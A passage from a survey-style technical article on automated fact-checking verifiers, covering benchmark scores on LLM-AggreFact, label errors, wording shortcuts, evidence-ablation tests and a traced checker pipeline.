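2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that establish it only together. For the claim that the Marlby repairs took less than a year, one sentence might give the date they began and the other the date the bridge reopened.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences but doesn't draw the conclusions. The document and the claim form a supported example.
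4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences, which gives an unsupported example. The researchers drop it if the remaining information still establishes the fact.

They also merged subsets of the facts into shorter claims, so the same claim often appears with one document that supports it and another that doesn't. A model can't infer the label of such a claim from its wording.

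The other method starts from real documents, because the invented ones may differ from those a verifier checks in practice. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence. A program then deletes the passage's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judges which of the summary's facts still follow from the remaining text.

The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI and trained Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, on the combined set. It averaged 74.7 on the ten datasets, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4 and 70.4 for AlignScore, an earlier verifier trained on 4.7 million examples. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. Bespoke Labs later built a version with 7 billion parameters, MiniCheck-7B, which averages 77.4 across all 11 datasets.

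### Verifiers that write a rationale

MiniCheck returns a verdict without an explanation. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (April 2026) trained a model with only 1 billion parameters to write a short rationale before answering yes or no. They had GPT-4o-mini write rationales and verdicts for the 30,400 claims in LLM-AggreFact's development split, and kept the 24,100 for which its verdict matched the human label. ThinknCheck scored 78.1, slightly above MiniCheck-7B. The same model trained on the same examples without rationales scored 57.5.

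The comparison with MiniCheck-7B, which ThinknCheck narrowly beat, is not quite fair because ThinknCheck trained on claims from the same datasets it was tested on. The 20-point gap between the two versions of ThinknCheck is also a doubtful measure of how much rationales help. MiniCheck's DeBERTa version is about a third of ThinknCheck's size and writes no rationale, yet it averaged 72.6 on the original ten datasets. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer either directly or after reasoning and found no difference in accuracy.

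The results on SciFact, the biomedical claims, suggest technical problems. The version without rationales had a balanced accuracy of 21.7, well below the 50 it would get by giving the same answer to every claim. MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0, but Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 89.8 for it on a cleaned sample of 89 SciFact claims. The differences in samples and measures are probably too small to explain this gap.

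Rao and colleagues also found that ThinknCheck was most accurate when its rationales were of medium length. When they were very short, the model tended to accept claims that shared words with the document, and when they were very long, it rejected too many supported claims. Difficult claims may lead to longer rationales, so forcing the model to write less might not help. Rationales helped little with arithmetic. On claims that the researchers made from school maths problems, ThinknCheck's accuracy was 52.2%, about chance, and rose to 61.0% after training on extra scientific and arithmetical examples.

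### Decision models

The top of the leaderboard in mid-November 2026 looked like this:

| System | Maker | Parameters | Average of 11 | AggreFact-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5 | 67.6 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0 | 67.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | not listed | 78.7 | 67.2 |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | not listed | 78.5 | 63.9 |
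| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8 | 67.8 |

All six are decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options, give each option a probability, and write no text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced Jev, TypeSafe's first public model of this kind, in September. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) describes the input as a state, a question and a set of options. In fact-checking, the state is the claim with its document, the question is whether the document supports the claim, and the options are "supported" and "not supported".

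*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) explains how Nimble gets such an answer from an ordinary language model without adding any layers. The prompt lists each option under a short code, such as a letter. The model computes a raw score for every token that could come next, and Nimble uses only the scores of the codes. Softmax turns these into probabilities, as in an NLI classifier, except that the user sets the labels in each request. Jev can still choose the wrong option, even though it can't invent text and Almeida writes that it "can't hallucinate".

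The main advantage of these models is their price. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development split. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93. In this test, GPT-6 Astra was stricter but not clearly more accurate. Balanced accuracy was 73.3 for Jev and 73.8 for GPT-6 Astra. Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted only 28. But Jev was right on seven more claims overall, so it must have wrongly rejected 25 fewer supported ones.

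They also tried a cheaper combination, in which GPT-6 Astra judged only the claims Jev was unsure about. This scored 74.1 at $2.92 per thousand claims, but giving GPT-6 Astra the same number of randomly chosen claims did just as well. So Jev's confidence was not much help in finding its mistakes, at least in a sample this small.

The choice of threshold also affects these scores. According to *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), Jev's yes/no probabilities rank answers well, but the usual threshold of 0.5 separates correct from incorrect answers poorly. A user with labelled examples from their own field could choose a better one. The leaderboard doesn't allow a separate threshold for each dataset, because it is meant to measure how verifiers perform on new material without adjustment.

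### GauntletScore

GauntletScore, the system that Hobbs and Hinson describe, combines several models and scored 79.51, just above nimble-v4-max. Both researchers founded and own shares in Genstrata, which sells it. They published its verdict on every test claim, so anyone can check the score, but nobody else can rerun the test because they keep the code, prompts and model names secret.

The system splits each claim into parts and asks three models, which the paper calls readers, about each part as a multiple-choice question. Readers A and B are decision models from commercial providers, and Reader C is a general-purpose frontier language model. The system starts with even odds that the part is true, then multiplies the odds by a capped factor for each answer. For example, two independent answers that each multiply the odds by four give odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both answers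 rest on the same source, the system counts them once, and the probability is 80%.

Readers A and B judge every claim, and Reader C joins unless both are confident that the claim is supported. A and B settled 5,911 claims without C, about a fifth of the total, and were right on 98.7% of them. If the readers disagree, a weighted vote decides. Evidence against a claim counts only if two readers agree on the contradiction.

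The researchers chose the rules on the development split, froze the system, and ran it once on the test split. The score's 95% confidence interval is 78.47 to 80.53. The system's lead over nimble-v4-max is 0.06 points, less than a single unsupported summary in AggreFact-CNN contributes to the score. On the same claims, Reader A alone scored 77.85 and Reader B 77.34, and these gaps are too large to be chance.

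Reader C alone did about as well as the whole system, although the researchers tested it on a sample of only 2,992 claims. The table gives that sample's averages over the 11 datasets.

| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0 |
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8 |
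| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |

Because two readers must agree, the system is less likely than Reader C to reject a claim, so it accepts more supported claims but misses more unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson consider this tradeoff worthwhile because false alarms waste experts' time and lead them to ignore the checker. They also cite the stored record of answers as an advantage, since it lets a reviewer see which part of a claim failed.

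The system's lead over its two cheaper readers grows with the length of the document:

| Words in the document | Claims | GauntletScore | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 8,524 | 80.99 | 80.20 | 80.49 |
| 200 to 399 | 11,185 | 80.17 | 78.45 | 77.62 |
| 400 to 799 | 6,056 | 75.75 | 74.17 | 73.91 |
| 800 and over | 3,555 | 77.44 | 74.71 | 74.30 |

Each row averages only the eight or nine datasets that have both labels at that length, so the rows cover different mixtures of claims and don't show how much length by itself lowers accuracy. The trend in the lead also has exceptions, including WiCE, where the system does worse than Reader A at every length because it rejects fair paraphrases and claims with a trivial missing detail. It accepts 71% of the supported claims there, while Reader A accepts 88%. The longest group starts at 800 words, far short of a 15,000-token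 contract, so these results provide little evidence about very long documents.

### News articles and their summaries

AggreFact-CNN is the dataset in LLM-AggreFact that most resembles checking a whole text. Each claim is a complete summary of a news article, and *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports an average length of 3.2 sentences. Most of the summaries are accurate, and the inaccurate ones are often wrong in a single detail.

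GauntletScore scored 76.45 there. The six systems with the highest overall averages scored between 63.9 and 67.8, and a version of FactCG had the best score on the leaderboard, 70.1. The table gives verdict counts for the 501 supported and 57 unsupported summaries, calculated from the published rates.

| System | Supported summaries accepted | Unsupported summaries caught | Balanced accuracy | Correct verdicts out of 558 |
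|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 476 (95.0%) | 33 (57.9%) | 76.5 | 509 |
| Reader A | 488 (97.4%) | 21 (36.8%) | 67.1 | 509 |
| Reader B | 492 (98.2%) | 19 (33.3%) | 65.8 | 511 |
| Accepts everything | 501 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 50.0 | 501 |

Reader A accepts almost every accurate summary but misses nearly two thirds of the inaccurate ones. GauntletScore catches 12 more inaccurate summaries but wrongly rejects 12 more accurate ones, so the two systems give the same number of correct verdicts. GauntletScore leads by nine points in balanced accuracy because that measure gives more weight to each inaccurate summary when inaccurate summaries are rare. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. About one in ten summaries here is inaccurate, and the trade gets worse where inaccurate texts are rarer.

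Hobbs and Hinson analysed the 15 summaries that their system judged correctly and Reader A did not. Eight of the correct verdicts came from checking a summary one sentence at a time and isolating a single wrong detail, typically two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, or a writer whom the article never names. AI agents did this analysis and no person checked it, but it fits two other results. R2F also gained from scoring sentences separately, and Godbole and Jia found that older verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported statements in summaries and long answers that copied most of their wording from the source.

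A reader may also be able to catch such errors without splitting the summary. Reader C, which read each summary whole, scored 75.0 on the sampled AggreFact-CNN claims, compared with 77.1 for GauntletScore. Much of GauntletScore's lead over the decision models could therefore come from including a stronger reader.

All these figures also depend on 57 summaries. The 95% interval for GauntletScore's balanced accuracy runs from 69.8 to 83.0. Reader A's catch rate of 21 out of 57 is compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 50%.

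### Equal averages and opposite errors

Two verifiers can have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite mistakes. On ExpertQA, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while the rates for MiniCheck-7B were almost exactly reversed. MiniCheck-7B would be the better choice here for finding false statements, but balanced accuracy does not show this.

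The two models were the best on the leaderboard at the time, yet they often disagreed about which claims to flag. On five of the study's 14 datasets (counting RAGTruth as four), the models agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. Each model's balance of errors also changed from one dataset to the next, so its errors on news summaries are a poor guide to its errors on meeting notes.

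These errors grow when a system combines sentence verdicts into a verdict on a whole text. Like R2F, Godbole and Jia counted a text as supported only if all its sentences were. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by up to 13 percentage points and the share of summaries with at least one such sentence by up to 30 points. Other verifiers overestimated both shares on the same summaries, although their balanced accuracy was similar. The error fell when a few labelled examples were used to set the threshold so that the verifier flagged about the right number of claims. Setting the threshold to maximise balanced accuracy made the estimates worse.

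### Doubtful labels

Some of what the benchmark counts as errors are probably mistakes in its labels. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and had four language models judge each one. If a model disagreed with the human label and three further AI judges found its reasoning sound, two of the researchers examined the example. They examined 344 and sorted them into three groups:

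- 117 had the wrong label.
- 159 were ambiguous.
- 68 were mistakes by the language model.

The model was therefore clearly wrong in only a fifth of these disagreements. In one ambiguous example from AggreFact-CNN, the right label depended on whether the annotator knew that Manchester United's nickname is the "Red Devils". In others, it depended on whether 1,000 is an acceptable rounding of 1,000.3.

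Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples produced ClearFacts, which Liu and colleagues used to compare ways of splitting claims. These changes raised MiniCheck-7B's macro F1 from 73.4 to 81.2, but the model fell from second place to fifth because larger models gained more. OpenAI's o1, for example, rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

The cleaning probably favours language models, because people examined only labels that differed from a language model's answer. A wrong label that matched all four models' answers would have stayed in the data. The researchers had filtered the examples beforehand and balanced the labels, and they warn against applying their figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the full datasets.

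AggreFact-CNN changed the most, with unsupported summaries in the sample falling from 47 to 21 after the cleaning. If the labels of the 57 unsupported summaries in the test split have similar errors, some of the summaries that Reader A "missed" were accurate, and systems that flagged them were wrongly scored as correct. Nobody has published a cleaned version of those 57 labels, so the size of this effect is unknown. In the same study, ExpertQA's unsupported claims fell from 50 to 29, which may help explain why every leading system scores only about 60 on that dataset.

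### Small gaps and public labels

The top five systems on the leaderboard are within one point of each other. The leaderboard doesn't publish confidence intervals, but the interval for GauntletScore is about two points wide, so the order of these five could easily change with another sample of claims. Comparing two systems on the same claims is more precise, but the smaller studies still can't separate close competitors. In the test by Do Rosario and Atef, the interval for the difference between Jev and GPT-6 Astra ran from 5.6 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 4.5 points in Jev's.

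The labels have also been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training. Hobbs and Hinson can't rule this out for their reader models, and the same doubt applies to every system on the leaderboard. They did check whether their own choices had inflated the score. The system scored 80.07 on the development claims they used to set its rules, 79.26 on fresh development claims and 79.51 on the test split, so the rules carry over well. But this comparison can't detect exposure in training, because the development labels were just as public as the test labels.

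## Whether the verdict rests on the evidence

A verifier can give the right label without using its evidence. The wording of a claim may reveal the label, or a language model may have learned the answer in training. Accuracy counts these verdicts as correct, so it can hide how little the verifier used the evidence. This matters most for new claims, because they were not in the model's training data and their wording may not follow the patterns of a benchmark.

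### Labels that show in the wording

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on ten NLI datasets with the premises removed. Such a classifier can't do inference, so it should do no better than always picking the most common label, but it did better on six of the ten datasets. On SNLI, a large dataset whose premises are image captions, it reached 69%, against 34% for the most common label. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, where crowd workers had written a hypothesis for each label. People who write many false statements in a row tend to reuse the same few devices.

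FEVER has the same weakness, because its annotators made many of their claims by altering true ones. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone. It labelled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, where guessing would give 33.3%, and the leading system that read the evidence was only about eight points ahead. To find the cause, the researchers calculated how often each two-word phrase *w* occurred under each label *l*, and ranked the phrases by local mutual information:

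$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}, \qquad \text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The factor *p(w,l)* keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. Most of the top phrases for "refuted" were negations. In the training claims, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 90% of those of "yet to" came from refuted claims.

A claim-only model could also use knowledge of the world. In a test of this, a simpler classifier scored 57.3% when trained with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% when trained with random ones, so most of the advantage over guessing seems to come from patterns in FEVER's own claims.

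*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports similar figures for RoBERTa, 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. Without the "not enough information" claims, the claim-only score rose to 79.1%. On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, which contain real-world claims, the claim-only model beat the one that was also given the accompanying text. Usmanova and colleagues also include claim-only models in their comparison to measure how well a model can predict the labels without evidence.

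### Tests that wording alone can't solve

Schuster, Shah and colleagues also built a test set in which the claim gives no clue. They took a FEVER pair and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that contradict the originals. Combining the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

| Claim | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
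|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | Refuted | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim is supported once and refuted once, so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. The test set has 956 pairs built from 239 originals. Three classifiers that had scored between 81% and 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored between 56% and 59% on the newly written pairs. The researchers had chosen originals that one of the three, the leading FEVER system, labelled correctly, but the accuracy of the other two dropped just as much. Some of the invented evidence also contradicts well-known facts, so background knowledge, for example about basketball, may have misled the models as much as the word "not" did. That would still be a failure, because a verifier should judge the claim against the evidence it receives.

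The researchers then tried to weaken the clues during training by giving extra weight to claims that contain a give-away phrase but don't have the label it usually signals. After this, only 35% of the weighted occurrences of "did not" came from refuted claims. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new pairs and fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on FEVER. Weakening the clues evidently did little to teach the model to read the evidence.

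Training on contrasting evidence worked much better. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) describes VitaminC, a dataset built partly from Wikipedia's edit history. One edit raised the sales of the Prius family of cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, which turns the claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million from supported to refuted. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences, found that 35% changed a fact, and wrote claims that one version supports and the other, where possible, refutes. With further invented edits to FEVER sentences, VitaminC has more than 400,000 claim-evidence pairs.

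A small verifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict on 56% of FEVER claims when the researchers replaced the evidence with a contrasting version. After training on both datasets, it changed 86% of them. Its accuracy on FEVER fell by less than a point, while its accuracy on the symmetric test set rose from 81.2% to 91.6%. The two models would look almost the same if judged by FEVER accuracy alone, though they differ greatly in how much they use the evidence.

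### What "not enough information" looks like in training

Shortcuts can also come from the evidence. A dataset needs examples in which the evidence doesn't settle the claim, and how researchers make those examples determines what a model learns from them. FEVER's first baseline had this problem when random Wikipedia sentences served as the evidence in those examples. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested the problem systematically on SciFact. They kept the supported and refuted examples comparable and varied only the evidence in the "not enough information" examples. For the hardest test, two annotators confirmed 54 cases in which the evidence is on topic but doesn't settle the claim.

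A verifier trained with a fixed "no evidence" marker scored perfectly on test examples with the same marker but recognised none of the 54 hard cases. It was confidently wrong on them, giving the correct label, "not enough information", an average probability of 1.3%. A verifier trained with unrelated passages recognised 22% of the hard cases and labelled 57% as supported. Training with passages that share many words with the claim, as real search results do, raised the share recognised to 69%.

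Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, handled the hard cases well before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on the marker alone it failed in the same way as the smaller verifiers. A score on this label therefore means little without a description of the evidence behind it.

### Verdicts from memory

Language models also draw on facts from their training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) compares methods on nine datasets using PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Phi-4-mini, a small model, averaged 76.5 with retrieved evidence and 69.1 without it. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, averaged 84.0 without evidence. This gap doesn't show whether memory beats search in general, but it shows how well a model can do on these benchmarks from memory alone. GPT-4.1 did worst on the multilingual dataset, where it scored 62.8,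 compared with 73.0 for Phi-4-mini with retrieval.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied Llama 3.1 inside a checker from the AVeriTeC contests. Without evidence, the model still gave a definite verdict on about half of the claims. The researchers then had it write imaginary fact-checks that supported, refuted or stayed neutral on each claim, and used these as search queries. About half of the evidence each version retrieved was unique to it, yet the final verdicts hardly changed. The different passages may have supported the same conclusion, or the model may have made little use of them. Changing only the search can't show which explanation is right.

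Memory also goes out of date. Schuster and colleagues gave the example of the claim that Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and the answers to 46% of them can change over time. Their benchmark therefore ties each label to a date and gives the verifier that date, which changed the scores of some models but not others.

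### Removing the evidence round by round

If a verdict depends on certain sentences, deleting them should change it. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues tested this in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) by deleting parts of the evidence. Training on such altered examples made their models better at recognising insufficient evidence. Lei and colleagues later deleted annotated sentences from WiCE documents and found that even good verifiers often kept their verdicts.

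Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, delete the sentences that the model itself cites:

1. The model receives a claim and a document and returns a verdict with the numbers of the sentences behind it.
2. A program deletes those sentences and puts the same claim to the model again.
3. The program repeats this until it has removed evidence four times.

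The test uses only supported and refuted claims. If $a_r$ is the accuracy after *r* removals, the study's main measures are

$$IS = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}, \qquad ER = 1 - \frac{a_4}{a_0}, \qquad IO = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=1}^{4} a_r$$

*IS*, immediate sensitivity, is the share of the original accuracy lost after one removal. *ER* is the share lost after four, and *IO* reflects the average accuracy over all the rounds. A model that relied entirely on the document and cited everything relevant in it would score close to 1 on all three. The table converts the published FEVER results back into accuracy, in per cent, so low numbers in the last two columns are good.

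| Model | Full document | After one removal | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| The same Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| The same Llama, trained with REAL | 95.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The middle column exaggerates the problem, because a document can state a fact twice, and a model that loses one sentence can then properly cite the other. A model can also cite too few sentences, and Llama's citations covered only 69% of the annotated evidence. These explanations are weaker after four removals, yet Llama still gave the original correct verdict on about a quarter of the claims.

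Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence. On FEVER, this fits Llama and, to a lesser extent, GPT-4o-mini, but Gemini and Qwen ended close to zero. On the other three datasets (SciFact, Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID), only Llama was still above 3% after four removals. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the study doesn't cover newer ones.

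The researchers also looked for signs of recall inside Llama. They recorded the model's internal state just before it answered, once with the document and once when it judged the claim from general knowledge alone. As they removed sentences from the document, the first state moved closer to the second on most of the datasets. This is consistent with the model falling back on memory, though a similar internal state doesn't prove that memory produced the verdict.

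### REAL

The training method in the same study, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), shows the model every claim twice. With the full document *S*, the correct output is the label $l^*$ and the gold evidence $E^*$. With the gold evidence deleted, the correct output is "not enough information" (NEI) and no citations:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) - \log P(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S \setminus E^*)$$

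The second term penalises a model that keeps its verdict after the marked evidence is deleted. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to decide each claim, but not every sentence that could decide it, so a document could still support the claim after the deletion. To reduce this problem, the researchers had three language models search each document for further evidence and added the sentences that at least two of them chose.

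Training Llama this way on FEVER almost eliminated verdicts without evidence, as the table shows. Without further training, the behaviour carried over to the other three datasets, where accuracy after one removal was between 3% and 7%. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the highest accuracy on FEVER, but the model kept nearly all its verdicts when the evidence was removed.

That contrast is less surprising than it looks. The researchers excluded claims labelled "not enough information" from the study, so the ordinary fine-tuned model had probably never seen that label as a correct answer. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on all three FEVER labels, including hard "not enough information" examples like those Qiu and colleagues used. The test also repeats REAL's training task, so it can't show how the model would handle altered evidence.

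REAL also has a drawback that the paper plays down. It was more accurate than the untrained Llama on all four datasets and about level with ordinary fine-tuning on three, but on Climate-FEVER it scored 74.9% against 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the lost points may have been correct answers from memory, which a stricter model no longer gives when the evidence is weak.

### Following the evidence through a checker

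Deng and colleagues looked for correct verdicts that a checker could reach without the evidence. A checker can also have all the evidence it needs and still get the verdict wrong. To find where this happens, Pavlíček and colleagues traced 293 claims through their own checker: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which includes claims written to defeat existing systems, and 100 from AVeriTeC. They ran every claim twice, once against small collections made from the annotators' evidence and once against the full collections. The verifier, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, received a packet of at most eight passages. For each claim, they recorded whether the annotated evidence was in the collection, the search results and the packet, and saved the model's verdict before and after a set of automatic checks.

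With the small collections, a single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The checker still labelled 34 supported or refuted claims "not enough information", even though the search had found complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave that label in 15 of those 33 cases, and the checks replaced its verdict in the other 18.

There are four checks, each meant to stop the system from asserting something it can't trace to a passage:

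- **Stance.** A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the model marked the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- **Coverage.** For "supported", the model must also report that the evidence covers the claim's assertions.
- **Conflict.** Passages on opposite sides require the verdict "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
- **Attribution.** If a claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

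The claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions failed the stance check, because the model wrote "supported" although it had marked the passage as refuting the claim. Five of the 18 cases followed this pattern, and in all five the right answer was "refuted". The check correctly detected the contradiction but could only withdraw the verdict. Taking the verdict from the passage stances instead would have given the right label every time. A claim-only model that had learned how often "incapable" appears in refuted FEVER claims would probably have done so too.

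The table shows what the checks did to all 293 verdicts. The coverage check never changed one.

| Check | Verdicts replaced | Right verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The attribution check caused most of the harm, partly because a list of words triggers it. It examined the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program mistook "states" for a verb. It also blocked a correct refutation of a claim that officials had declared Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case by 11 March 2020. The word "declared" triggered the check, although the claim was about the case and not about anyone's statement. On AVeriTeC the checks cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than a program that always answers "refuted"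 would get.

Better triggers could fix much of this. Pavlíček and colleagues don't recommend removing the checks, since a reader can't do much with a verdict that no passage supports, even if it is right. They argue that the checks have their own error rate, which is hidden in end-to-end accuracy because the errors look like excessive caution by the model.

In the 15 cases where the model itself declined to decide, it mostly required more explicit evidence than the annotators did. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the model didn't treat this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. That answer is defensible, since a film can be both. Four AVeriTeC claims came from satirical or fabricated news, and the model didn't treat their origin as settling whether the event had happened. Four others needed a further step, such as dividing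 one count by another to check a percentage. Claude, a language model, proposed these categories and no person checked them independently, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

### Ten models on the same evidence

Using a different model might not have prevented these errors. The researchers gave ten models, ranging from 9 to 122 billion parameters, the same packets for the 293 claims. All ten answered "not enough information" on some of the 215 claims labeled supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen did so on 17 claims, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen on 28, and the most cautious model on 82. For 26 claims, at least seven of the ten models ended with that answer, which suggests the difficulty lies partly in the claims or their labels.

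The contradiction in the Labor Day case recurred. In 27 replies from eight of the models, the verdict field gave one answer while every passage the model had marked with confidence pointed to the other. The passages gave the correct label in 19 of the 27. Overall, the checks removed 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones.

Unlike the main experiment, this one didn't check whether the packets contained the annotated evidence, so some of the cautious answers may have been justified. It also used an earlier prompt and left out the attribution check. The counts are better for comparing the ten models than for judging how often any of them misreads complete evidence.

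### The same claims against full collections

Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC when the checker tested claims against the full collections. The table shows what happened to the evidence for the claims the checker got wrong, excluding Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information".

| Errors on claims with annotated evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
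|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The rise from 62 to 90 errors comes entirely from AVeriTeC, since the Wikipedia claims account for 27 in both columns. The definition of complete evidence for AVeriTeC also changes. With the small collections it means the annotators' own answers, but with the full ones it means at least one passage from every web page the annotators cited, which may not be the relevant passage. The categories show where the annotated evidence went missing, but the checker might have found other sufficient evidence.

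On the Wikipedia claims, almost all of the loss was on those labelled "not enough information". The checker got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collections and 14 with the full ones. Much of the success with the small collections was easy, because for 39 of the 65 claims they contained nothing on the subject, and the checker got 38 of those right. For the other 26, the small collections contained evidence for a closely related claim, and the checker got only 11 right. Qiu and colleagues describe this gap between missing evidence and insufficient evidence. Wikipedia as a whole nearly always has something on the subject, and in 48 of its 51 errors with the full collections, the checker answered "supported" or "refuted". Nobody checked whether pages that FEVER's annotators had missed justified some of those verdicts.

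Losing evidence made surprisingly little difference to the other 128 Wikipedia claims. The model received complete evidence for 127 of them with the small collections and 109 with the full ones, but it judged 101 correctly both times. Other passages may have served just as well as the annotated ones, or the model may have filled the gaps from memory. The study didn't test for memory, although Deng and colleagues did.

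Follow-up searches didn't recover the lost accuracy. In the simplest method, the model judges whether the packet is sufficient, and another search is run if it isn't. In one run this corrected seven verdicts and spoiled one, but used more than twice as many model calls. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time. An agent that chooses its own searches did no better on the 714 further Wikipedia claims, where it corrected 75 verdicts and spoiled 86. Accuracy changed by −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +2.1, which makes a large gain on such claims unlikely. The AVeriTeC comparison has only 100 claims, too few to rule out a gain of several points.

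### Different verdicts on identical requests

Some verdicts changed between runs even when the requests to the model were identical. The researchers ran the single-search version twice with the same settings, including a temperature of zero (which makes the model pick the most probable next token each time) and a fixed random seed. With the small collections, all 293 requests were identical and 20 verdicts changed. With the full collections, 292 requests were identical and 32 verdicts changed.

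Average accuracy barely reflects these changes in verdict. In the full-collection runs, ten verdicts went from right to wrong and eleven from wrong to right, so the number of correct verdicts rose from 151 to 152. Someone checking a single claim would have had roughly a one in ten chance of getting a different answer on the second run.

The cause is uncertain. The server had been reloading the model about a hundred times an hour and, according to its logs, reusing stored results from earlier prompts. When a single loaded copy of the model handled all the calls, the replies to the single-search version matched those of the first run for 292 of 293 claims. But another repeat remains unexplained, and no experiment isolated the effect of the stored results.

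Because of this instability, Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat differences of up to four points as evidence that one method is better. Their main runs also used only one fairly small model. They had used all 293 claims while developing the checker, so its accuracy on unfamiliar claims could differ. The 714 claims were new to the system, but they come only from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and only the single search and the agent were tested on them. On the FEVER part of that set, the single search scored 63.4%, close to its 62% on the original claims.

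## Using verdicts to flag disinformation

A newsroom or platform can run a checker over incoming articles and flag the ones it rejects, either for a person to examine or with a label that readers see. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the kind of story such a system is meant to catch. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and Kremlin-aligned outlets falsely reported that the Ukrainians had done it. A flag on an article repeating that report could mean any of four things:

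- The documents the checker searched don't support the report.
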